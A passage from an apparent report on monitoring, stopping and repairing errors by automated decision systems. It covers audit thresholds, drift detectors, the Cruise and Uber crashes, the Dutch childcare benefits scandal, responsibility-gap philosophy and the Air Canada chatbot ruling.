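√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*))

which is 2.8 here. The line is therefore at 8 + 3 × 2.8, or 16.4, and the alarm sounds at 17 errors.

At the normal error rate, an audit finds 17 or more errors in only about one month in 300, so the office should expect a false alarm about once in 25 years. If the true error rate doubles to 4%, the expected number of errors is 16, one below the alarm threshold, and the alarm sounds in about 43% of months. The average wait for an alarm is then 1 divided by 0.43, or about 2.3 months. The system makes 200 extra wrong decisions a month, or about 460 over the average wait. The office also has a one in ten chance of going four months without an alarm.

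The office could shorten the wait by auditing more claims or by lowering the alarm threshold. It could also keep a running total, a method called cumulative sum (CUSUM). *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites researchers who have applied it to clinical AI. In one version, the office subtracts 12 from each month's number of errors and adds the result to the total, which never falls below zero. It investigates when the total reaches 5. Months with 14 and 15 errors would not set off the ordinary alarm, but they would bring the total to 2 and then to 5.

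| Monthly audit | Staff time | False alarms | Average wait if the error rate doubles | Extra wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 claims, alarm at 17 errors | 133 hours | One in 25 years | 2.3 months | 460 |
| 400 claims, running total | 133 hours | One in 19 years | 1.9 months | 380 |
| 400 claims, alarm at 14 errors | 133 hours | One in 2.5 years | 1.4 months | 270 |
| 800 claims, alarm at 28 errors | 267 hours | One in more than 20 years | 1.3 months | 250 |

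Doubling the audit costs another €4,000 a month at €30 an hour. Lowering the alarm threshold to 14 shortens the wait by almost as much and adds one needless investigation every two and a half years. The lower threshold is the better choice for this office. It would be less attractive in an office with ten such charts, where staff would get about four false alarms a year and might start to ignore them.

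The choice of which claims to audit matters more than either adjustment. Auditing 400 refusals takes the same 133 hours as auditing 400 claims of all kinds. Since 5% of refusals are normally wrong, the office would expect 20 errors, and the three-standard-deviation rule sets the alarm at 34. If the number of wrongful refusals doubled, the alarm would sound in the first month about 86% of the time. An audit of all claims would include only about 80 refusals, so the same doubling would raise the expected number of errors only from 8 to 12. Auditing refusals alone would not detect wrongful payments, so the office might also audit a smaller sample of payments.

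All these audits are slow because people have to work out the right answers. Drift detectors are programs that avoid this delay by comparing new cases with older ones and raising an alarm when they look different. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports how often four common detectors raised false alarms over 30 days of monitoring. One of them, the population stability index, sorts cases into bands and compares the share in each band with the earlier share. With fewer than 200 cases per check, it raised a false alarm nearly every day. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two distributions, had the best balance between avoiding false alarms and detecting real changes. Another detector raised few false alarms but missed nearly every real change. A standard correction for repeated testing reduced false alarms but also made the detectors less sensitive.

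The benefits office receives about 500 claims per working day, enough for a daily check, but a small district with 50 would do better to combine several days' claims. A correct alarm shows that the cases have changed, but not whether the decisions have become worse. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that a system is safe either, since the veterans' model got worse while its patients' recorded characteristics stayed much the same.

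### What hospitals have learned from live monitoring

Hospitals have used predictive models for longer than most public offices have, yet researchers have published little about how to monitor them in use. The 18 studies that El Arab and colleagues found for their July 2026 review came mostly from high-income countries and focused disproportionately on radiology. None was a trial comparing ways of monitoring. In their review of 25 earlier reviews, El Arab and colleagues found that nearly everyone recommends monitoring but that methods, alarm thresholds and responses vary widely. Although hospitals can find plenty of advice on what to measure, they have almost no evidence about which approach protects patients best.

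Many hospitals don't monitor their AI. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of the hospitals that monitored had no continuous way to detect drift.

An average is not enough because it can hide variation in a system's performance. The same review cites a model for diagnosing COVID-19 whose AUROC was about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks in use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 in different parts of that period. El Arab and colleagues describe a monitored system whose false alarms varied with the manufacturer of the scanner. Drift is common enough to look for, but it is not inevitable. In another study, a model's performance held steady even though conditions in the hospital changed.

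Once a system is in use, its successes can also look like failures, a problem that testing before launch avoids. Suppose a model warns that a patient will develop sepsis, doctors give antibiotics, and the patient stays well. The records show a warning without sepsis, which counts as a false alarm, so the model appears less accurate when doctors respond well. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model may start to rate such patients as low risk. El Arab and colleagues cite a study in which a method that accounted for this effect could avoid harmful retraining.

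Regulators' records of incidents with medical devices fill few of these gaps. *From model failure to system harm* notes that the records do not fully link software updates to later incidents, so an investigator may be unable to tell which version caused harm. Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026) write in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* that EU law requires manufacturers to report statistically significant rises in minor incidents, but manufacturers depend on hospitals to notice the incidents first. People report few of the problems with medical devices, so *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* also recommends rereading randomly chosen X-rays.

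### Stopping rules and a working fallback

An alarm protects nobody unless someone acts on it. The benefits office could adopt these rules before launch:

- At 14 errors in the monthly audit of all claims, an analyst looks for the cause and reports within five working days.
- At 17 errors, or at 34 in the audit of refusals, caseworkers take over all refusals until the analyst has found the cause and the provider has fixed it.
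- If the provider changes the system without notice, the office returns to the previous version until it has rerun its tests.
- If a fault stops payments that people already receive, the office restores the payments the same day and investigates afterwards.

A manager who waits for a second alarm before acting will probably dismiss a real fault. If the error rate has doubled to 4%, there is about a 57% chance that next month's audit will find fewer than the 17 errors needed to trigger another alarm. Managers can always find a reason to wait, such as unusually strict auditors or an unusually busy month, and the most tempting is the belief that the next audit will settle the matter.

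The stopping rules also require enough staff to take over the system's work. An office that dismissed its caseworkers when the system arrived cannot realistically switch it off. If caseworkers spend 20 minutes on each claim, taking over 2,000 refusals a month requires 667 hours. The city's two caseworkers have 280, so they would fall behind by about 1,160 claims a month. Stopping the whole system would require about 24 full-time caseworkers.

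The city can prepare for this by requiring the provider to keep the previous version ready to run, although that won't help if the rules have changed since. It can train staff from other departments and have them decide some claims by hand every few months, which also slows the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. And it can make provisional payments to people whose claims are waiting, though some of them won't qualify.

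### Finding and repairing past errors

Stopping the system protects future claimants, but the people it has already refused still have not been paid. Suppose the analyst traces the alarm to an update three months earlier that made the system count private loans as wages. The audits found only a few of these cases, so the office has to search all 6,000 refusals since the update for signs of the fault, such as a single large transfer from a private person. If the search finds 900 claims, caseworkers will need 300 hours to reread them.

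The search may miss some affected people. The office can reread a random 300 of the other 5,100 refusals, and if none shows the fault, probably fewer than 1% of the 5,100 have it. That could still be about 50 people, so the office should also publish a notice that describes the fault and explains how to ask for a check.

The office should correct the wrong decisions it finds without waiting for anyone to apply. Many people would not answer a letter that only invited them to appeal, just as many did not answer Robodebt's letters. The office should write to tell people which decision was wrong, explain the mistake in plain words, and say how much it will pay and when. If the false income led to a debt or a fraud marker, the office also has to delete it and notify any other organisation that received it.

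Claimants also need a way to appeal, because searches will miss some errors and some people will dispute the correction. An appeal should go to someone who took no part in the decision and can consider new facts. An appeal can also help other claimants if the office fixes the cause of the error, which the department behind Robodebt did not do. The office could search for similar cases whenever two successful appeals in a month have the same cause.

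Some losses, such as bank charges or the cost of moving, remain after the office has paid the arrears. A fixed sum reaches people quickly but gives some too much and others too little. An individual assessment can match the loss more closely, but it takes longer and requires proof that people may no longer have. The office could pay a modest fixed sum at once and assess larger losses afterwards.

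### Why repair doesn't depend on negligence

Suppose the city did everything it reasonably could. It tested the system, audited it every month and stopped it on the day of the alarm, but 50 families lost their rent support because of a fault that nobody could have foreseen. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the city still owes the families an explanation and a remedy.

The unpaid benefit is the easiest part. The law entitled the families to the money no matter how careful the city was, and the mistake left the city holding it.

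Deciding who should bear the losses from late fees and evictions requires a further argument. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker did nothing wrong, but most people think the hiker should pay for the furniture, because the owner should not have to bear the cost of someone else's rescue. Similarly, the city may be justified in using a system that saves staff time even though some decisions will be wrong, but it doesn't follow that the families who happen to get those decisions should bear the losses while everyone else benefits.

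The comparison is imperfect because the hiker chose which furniture to burn, while the city did not choose which families would be harmed. But the city knew that some would be, and it can spread their losses over all the residents who benefit from the system. Doing so also gives the families a better reason to accept the risk, which Hansson's test of a fair social system requires.

The case for disclosure is even stronger, because the city knows about the fault and the families usually do not. A claimant who believes the refusal was correct won't appeal, and may not apply again even after losing a job. Even if nobody was to blame for the original error, once the city knows about it, every further month a family goes without money results from the city's choice to stay silent.

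One objection to making organisations pay for blameless errors is that they will stop looking for errors. An office whose audit finds 50 victims has to compensate them, and it can avoid that expense by not auditing. This is a good reason to have outsiders do some of the auditing and to punish concealment far more severely than error, but it doesn't show that the families should bear the loss. Another objection is that constant disclosure would alarm people over trifles, but for an error of €2, the office can simply correct the payment and mention the fault in a public report.

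### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres) while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

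Cruise met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said that the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, while Cruise insisted that it had played the whole recording. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that a poor internet connection may have prevented officials from seeing the dragging. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it, because they had planned to rely on the video to show it. Cruise's first written reports to the federal road-safety regulator also left out the dragging.

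Cruise could plausibly blame the human driver for the first impact, but the dragging revealed a fault that any of the company's other taxis might repeat. Regulators needed to know about it to decide whether those taxis should stay on the road. The taxis kept running for another three weeks, until California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. In November the company recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a collision.

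The chief executive resigned that month, and Cruise then cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the crash was not the only cause.

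Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise's employees set out to mislead the regulators. Even if that is right, the disclosure failed because it left officials to discover the most important fact for themselves. An organisation that reports a failure should state in words, in the first paragraph, the worst thing it knows.

### Repair after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, stopped their childcare benefits and demanded large sums back. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications to check, and applicants without Dutch nationality could receive a higher risk score. Strict rules caused much of the remaining harm, since a small paperwork mistake could cost a family a whole year's benefit. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026)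 lists serious debts, divorces and the removal of children from their parents among the results.

The scandal became public in 2018, and in 2020 the government decided to compensate the victims, expecting several thousand. By the end of 2025 it had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications, according to an official letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. It had recognised 43,753 victims, and the work had cost about €6.9 billion, as the government reported in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400.

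The compensation scheme also made errors. A quick first check turned away 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims, about a third of all recognised victims. The scheme may have wrongly compensated even more people. According to NL Times, sources told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents had not been victims. At €30,000 or more each, they would have received at least €600 million.

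The dispute concerns parents whose benefits the authority had supposedly stopped without sending a letter, which left them no chance to respond. The government treated the missing letter as proof of unfair treatment. Officials warned from the start that records showed many of these parents had received letters, but senior officials and politicians did not let staff use the records. They assumed the records were incomplete, and according to NRC's sources they also feared being accused of treating citizens unfairly again. The ministry replied that, without reassessing every file, nobody could say how many parents had wrongly received money.

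The government had disbelieved parents for years, so it had good reason to give them the benefit of the doubt. But it could still have consulted its own records and decided doubtful cases in the parents' favour. The flat minimum also raised the stakes of every decision, because each one determined whether a parent received €30,000 or nothing.

Delay has been the other main problem. At the end of 2025, 8,703 objections were still open. Courts had ordered the compensation agency 17,937 times to decide by a set date, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines (79%). By March 2026 about 19,000 parents had applied for compensation for losses beyond the basic amount, and about 3,300 had received an outcome.

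Many of the others are waiting for SGH, a foundation that hears parents' stories and works out their losses. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that SGH was completing about 300 cases a month in September 2026. It needs to complete at least 675 a month for the government to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027. If the pace doesn't change, SGH will fall about 5,600 cases short over the remaining 15 months.

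The government had hoped that more parents would enter their losses on its website, where they can get an offer within a month. SGH takes three times as long, and in some regions parents have to queue first. Four out of five choose SGH anyway, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Perhaps they want someone to listen to them, which would fit the claim that people are owed a hearing. They may also expect more money. Early in 2026, members of parliament cited an average of €72,937 through SGH and about €26,000 through an older commission, according to a document in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official publications. The two bodies may have dealt with different kinds of cases, but a large unexplained gap makes it hard for parents to trust whichever offer they get.

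Money cannot make up for some of the harm. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) describes two sisters, aged 12 and 13, who had only recently come home from a foster family. The government had promised to re-examine the files of all the children removed from affected families, but in September 2026 it emerged that it would not do so for now. Children have also gone to court themselves, and on 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for the harm suffered by the children of one affected parent. The following week, three members of parliament, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), asked the government about it in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. If other courts follow the ruling, the state may owe compensation to many people who never applied for a benefit themselves.

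## Deciding who is responsible for oversight

The word "responsible" can describe who must do the oversight, who deserves blame for a failure, or who must pay for it. For example, a Dutch parent can receive €30,000 for a wrongly stopped childcare benefit without first showing which official was to blame. An organisation that has settled one of these questions can easily appear to have settled the others, but it still has to decide who must do the oversight before anything goes wrong.

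Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office misses a wrongful refusal because managers allow only 100 seconds for each file. The caseworker had a duty to check the file, the managers deserve most of the blame, and the city owes the claimant the money. If the city disciplines the caseworker and does nothing else, the claimant still won't have the money, and caseworkers will still have only 100 seconds for each file.

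### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines will cause some harms for which we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible. The argument has five steps:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose among suitable actions.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual tells operators what the machine will do, so they answer for the results when it works as described. If it does something else, the manufacturer answers.
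3. A machine that goes on learning in use changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. People often cannot supervise it either, because it is too fast, has information they lack, or would cost too much to watch.
5. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of the machine's actions to be responsible for them.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors to improve. Matthias thought society would not give up such machines and would have to find a way, in law and morality, to deal with the responsibility gap.

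The argument is weakest where it moves from unpredictable actions to a lack of responsibility, because people can be responsible for a risk without being able to predict whom it will harm. The city can't predict which of its 10,000 monthly claims the system will get wrong, but it knows there will be about 200 errors, and it chose to run the system anyway. Similarly, a drug company doesn't know which patients will react badly to a medicine, but we still blame it if it hides how many will. Matthias rejects this kind of reply because a statistic is no guarantee against errors, though he accepts part of it in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers.

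The argument also fits some systems better than others. The benefits system changes when the provider updates it and does not learn from each claim it decides, so between updates the city uses the version it tested.

Even a careful city will still be unable to foresee some faults. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for those, just as nobody does in another of Matthias's examples, where a sandstorm causes a technician on Earth to lose a vehicle on Mars. But the city owes the victims a remedy whether or not anyone is to blame, so they need not be worse off when nobody is.

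More often, somebody was at fault but nobody can find out who. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out afterwards who was responsible. A deployer can make this much easier by recording who approved each version, who set the time allowed for review and who received each warning.

### Meaningful human control

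Another reply is to design systems so that no gap appears. Campaigners and governments had called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without agreeing on what the phrase meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions that any system must meet to be under such control.

Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in a situation and to the facts that bear on them. A system can produce good results without doing this. In one example, software learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A benefits system could make a similar mistake if it learned to refuse people with two employers because many of them had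 hidden income in past cases. Its decisions would often be right, but they would not depend on whether the claimant had declared both wages.

Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but we can trace responsibility back to the decision to drink. With complex technology, we can sometimes trace responsibility to someone other than the operator. If a pilot has made reasonable checks and the aircraft's software then makes a collision unavoidable, the fault may lie with the people who designed or inspected the software. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks possible.

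Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a gap can arise when no single person meets both parts of the tracing condition. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that military commanders will decide when it is safe to use. The commanders accept the decision is theirs, but poor training has led them to overestimate the weapon. Similarly, a provider's engineers might know that the benefits system misreads the income of people with two jobs and expect the city to check for this. The city's managers might know they must answer for refusals but not know about the fault.

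This account treats the gap as something people can close, for example by telling the managers about the fault, which makes it more useful to a deployer than Matthias's account. However, having control in this sense does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack is in control by these standards and fully to blame.

The tracing condition might also seem too easy to meet, because it requires only one person. An organisation could train a junior overseer in the system's limits, tell them that they are answerable, and blame them after every accident. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would reject this arrangement if the overseer could not do the job in practice, since they want designers to study when people are able and motivated to take over. A central issue in the Uber crash was whether the safety driver was able and motivated to do so.

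### What happened in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software was approaching at about 44 mph (70 km/h), with a safety driver behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board gives the sequence of events in its accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

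| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No sign of Herzberg yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
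| 1.2 | Finds that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), killing her |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its drivers to expect them.

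The designers had added the one-second pause because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. They relied on the driver to act during the pause, but the software did not alert the driver when it began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not if it could only reduce the impact.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but an independent test on a closed track also found that the system avoided a dummy or greatly reduced the speed of impact. After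 the crash, Uber showed that a safer arrangement had been possible when it changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo so that both systems could run together.

### The driver's fault and Uber's

The driver was seriously at fault. According to the NTSB, the driver looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds, and 23 times in the last three minutes. A television show was streaming to the driver's phone throughout the trip. The driver told investigators that they had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records did not support this. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) describes a different account that the defence gave in court, in which the driver was still not watching the road, but was reading a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on a phone on the passenger seat.

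The driver could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond. Streetlights lit her path and nothing blocked the view. The driver had completed at least three weeks of training, had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode and was not allowed to use a phone while working.

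Uber's part in the Tempe crash began months earlier. Until the autumn of 2017, it had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to make notes about the software. It then gave both tasks to one person, partly so that it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two. Uber filmed its drivers but rarely checked the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked recordings of the driver in the crash, who had received a performance award at the end of 2017.

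Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor either the road or the software as the probable cause of the crash. It said Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, which is the loss of vigilance that sets in when an automatic system usually works. The other contributing factors it listed were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs.

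The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent others, and its rules exclude assigning fault or liability, so its finding of "probable cause" is not a verdict about who was most to blame. Prosecutors, who do assign fault, declined to charge Uber and charged the driver with negligent homicide. In July 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge imposed three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that the driver had "one job and one job only". The defence replied that Uber had failed to take steps such as adding a second employee, according to NHPR. Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family (Streetsblog, 2019).

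Uber had a duty to supervise the driver, who was responsible for watching the road. Only the driver faced criminal charges, but Uber paid the family.

### Was the driver a moral crumple zone?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compared some human operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. As the nearest human, such an operator takes the blame for an accident despite having barely controlled the system, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

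The Tempe driver fits the description only in part. The driver had control, because touching the brake or the steering wheel would have switched off the software at once. The NTSB called the 26.5-second glance a clear example of deliberate distraction, which is different from letting one's mind wander on an empty road. A company can reasonably expect a trained driver not to watch television, and the driver would have been to blame even if Uber had done everything right.

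The comparison helps explain how the authorities distributed the blame. The NTSB described long visual distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber had caught 18 drivers using phones though it hardly checked, so it had good reason to expect that others were doing the same. Even if the driver in Tempe had been attentive that night, the next distracted driver would have been using the same software with emergency braking switched off, and convicting one driver did not fix that.

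Uber is still at fault despite the driver's guilt, and its failures do little to excuse the driver, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them. If two people each leave a gate unlocked and a child wanders out, both can be fully at fault. There may have been legal reasons not to charge Uber, since crimes such as homicide are hard to prove against an organisation. Even so, the decision not to charge it gave other companies little reason to expect criminal charges for poor supervision.

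One test of whether an overseer is becoming a crumple zone is whether a conscientious person in the same job would have prevented the harm. In Tempe, such a person probably would have, but a conscientious caseworker with 100 seconds for each file often would not. That caseworker lacks one or more of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, and blaming the caseworker protects whoever designed the job. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) cites a warning that when doctors bring patients into decisions made with AI, patients as well as doctors can end up as scapegoats for the software's failures.

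### How decision support changes felt responsibility

Software that helps overseers can also change how responsible they feel. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people recruited online watched ten short videos of an autonomous delivery drone. In each video, an alarm signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather. The video stopped ten seconds later, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all.

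A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe. The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups that could choose from six, four, two or one of the actions. The correct action was always available in the first nine flights. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so every participant experienced at least one. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how responsible they, the system and its developer were for the crash.

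People with one available action felt less responsible than people in each of the other groups. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly from one another. The number of actions accounted for about 36% of the variation in how participants ranked on their own responsibility, but only about 4% of the variation in their ratings of the system. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between groups.

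The group with one action made faster and more accurate decisions in the first nine flights, as expected, because the only action they could take was the right one. More strikingly, people with two actions did no better than people with six. Participants rejected all the available actions in fewer than 2% of decisions. Even those who disagreed with the only action offered had no better alternative.

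Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing felt responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. The experiment supports this, but people can feel responsible without being responsible. Nobody could have prevented the tenth crash, yet the people who had a choice felt more responsible for it. An employer could exploit this by giving overseers two buttons that make no difference. The overseers might then accept blame for outcomes they had no power to change. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices.

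The participants were not trained overseers, and no real drone crashed, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in a real workplace. Still, the result gives the benefits office a reason to avoid a screen that only lets caseworkers confirm refusals. The office shouldn't describe caseworkers as responsible for decisions they can't change, and the screen should make it obvious when they can change one.

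### Can an organisation answer for everything it deploys?

A simpler reply to the responsibility gap is that an organisation can always answer for the systems it uses. It chose the system, set the conditions of its use and can stop using it. It can also apologise, explain, pay compensation and change its practice after an error, even if no employee could have predicted that error.

This seems right about payment and the duty to oversee, but less convincing about blame. An organisation does not feel guilt, and its penalties usually fall on other people. A fine on a company reduces its shareholders' profits, and compensation from a city comes out of its residents' taxes, while the manager who ignored a warning may have moved to another job. If "the city is responsible" means that no official ever has to explain a decision, the gap in responsibility remains but is harder to see.

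One solution is for the organisation to answer to the people harmed, and for named people inside it to answer to the organisation. A claimant then deals only with the city and doesn't have to prove which employee or supplier made the mistake. The city, which has the records, has to find out. In Robodebt, both parts failed for years. The department did not put things right for its recipients, and officials who knew about the legal doubts were not held accountable.

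### Comparing the candidates

Who should have which duty depends partly on what people know, what they can change, how they benefit and how much of a burden it would be for them to act. Professional users are people who use a system in their own work without a formal job of overseeing it, such as doctors who consult a diagnostic tool. They are also candidates for these duties, but the report has not yet compared them with the others.

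| Candidate | Knowledge | Power to act | Benefit | Cost of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | How the system works and where it has failed for other customers | Can fix the cause everywhere | Sales | Engineering time, shared among all customers |
| Deployer's managers | Local error rates, complaints and staffing | Can change the job, limit the system or stop it | Savings in staff time | Money, delay and an awkward admission |
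| Front-line overseer | The single file on the screen | Can correct one decision and raise an alarm | Wages, and perhaps lighter work | Time and possible trouble with supervisors |
| Professional user | The patient or client, and the subject | Can ignore the output | Faster work, perhaps better results | Extra work on every case |
| Regulator | Patterns across organisations, if they report them | Can order changes, fine or ban | None directly | Scarce staff and slow procedures |

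The provider is the best party to make responsible for fixing faults, because one repair protects claimants in every city that uses the software. It also knows things that no customer can discover by reading files. However, it doesn't see how a city staffs its reviews or what happens to a family after a refusal, and it has a commercial reason to describe its product favourably.

Managers at the deployer are the strongest candidates for overall responsibility. They chose the system and can stop it, and they decide how long caseworkers have for each file. Much of the money the system saves goes into their budget. Managers who can't understand the model can still ask for its error rate and notice if nobody has measured it.

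Front-line overseers are the only people who can stop a particular wrongful refusal before the letter goes out, so they presumably have some duty to try. But they have little power over the conditions that determine whether they succeed, so their duty should be only to work carefully and report honestly within the time they have. An overseer who watches television instead of reading files has broken that duty.

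A professional user has more independence. A doctor owes patients a standard of care whatever the software recommends, and patients have good reason to want one person who can't blame the computer for a decision. The duty becomes unfair when the hospital gives the doctor no way to judge the tool. A doctor can question one patient's sepsis alert, but can't be expected to discover that the model misses two-thirds of cases.

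Regulators can spot a fault that occurs in ten cities, even if each city would mistake it for bad luck. They can also set a minimum standard for everyone, so that a careful company doesn't lose business to a careless one. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB criticised Arizona for having no process to examine the safety of a test before approving it. But regulators act slowly and from a distance, and no regulator could read the city's 2,000 monthly refusals in time.

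The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), suggested placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For example, when an update made the benefits system count private loans as wages, about 300 refusals a month showed signs of the fault. If the provider needs 40 hours at €100 an hour to fix it, the repair costs €4,000 once. Until then, the city can have caseworkers read those 300 files in full, which takes 100 hours and costs €3,000 a month. Without a warning, the caseworkers would have to check all 2,000 refusals for the fault. At six minutes each, that would cost €6,000 a month, and they might still miss half the errors.

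The provider should therefore fix the fault, and the city should contain it until then. Cost alone doesn't settle who should pay the claimants. Even if the cheapest way to avoid a loss was for the claimant to send in a letter from the person who lent the money, leaving the claimant to bear the loss would be unfair, because the city and the provider chose the risk and gained from it.

### Sharing responsibility without losing it

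No single party has enough knowledge and power to handle all oversight, so some responsibility has to be shared. Sharing can make oversight safer, as it would have if Uber had kept a second person in the car, but it also risks everyone expecting someone else to act.

Adding a second reviewer helps only if both reviewers keep checking carefully. Suppose one reviewer catches half of the errors. If a second, equally good reviewer works independently, only a quarter of the errors get past both. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only a quarter, about 56% get through (0.75 × 0.75), compared with 50% for one reviewer alone.

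The city can reduce this danger by assigning each task to one person, with a named deputy, rather than giving them all to a committee. It also needs to settle what happens where tasks meet. If the provider must report known faults, the contract should name the official who receives the report and set a deadline for responding. Otherwise the engineers could send a warning that the managers never see, and both groups could deny responsibility.

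### What the law says about paying

Civil courts have been reluctant to excuse organisations that blame their software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that customers could apply for the reduction after travelling. According to another page on the website, they could not, and the airline refused to pay.

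Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its information accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it supports the view that an organisation is responsible for the systems it deploys.

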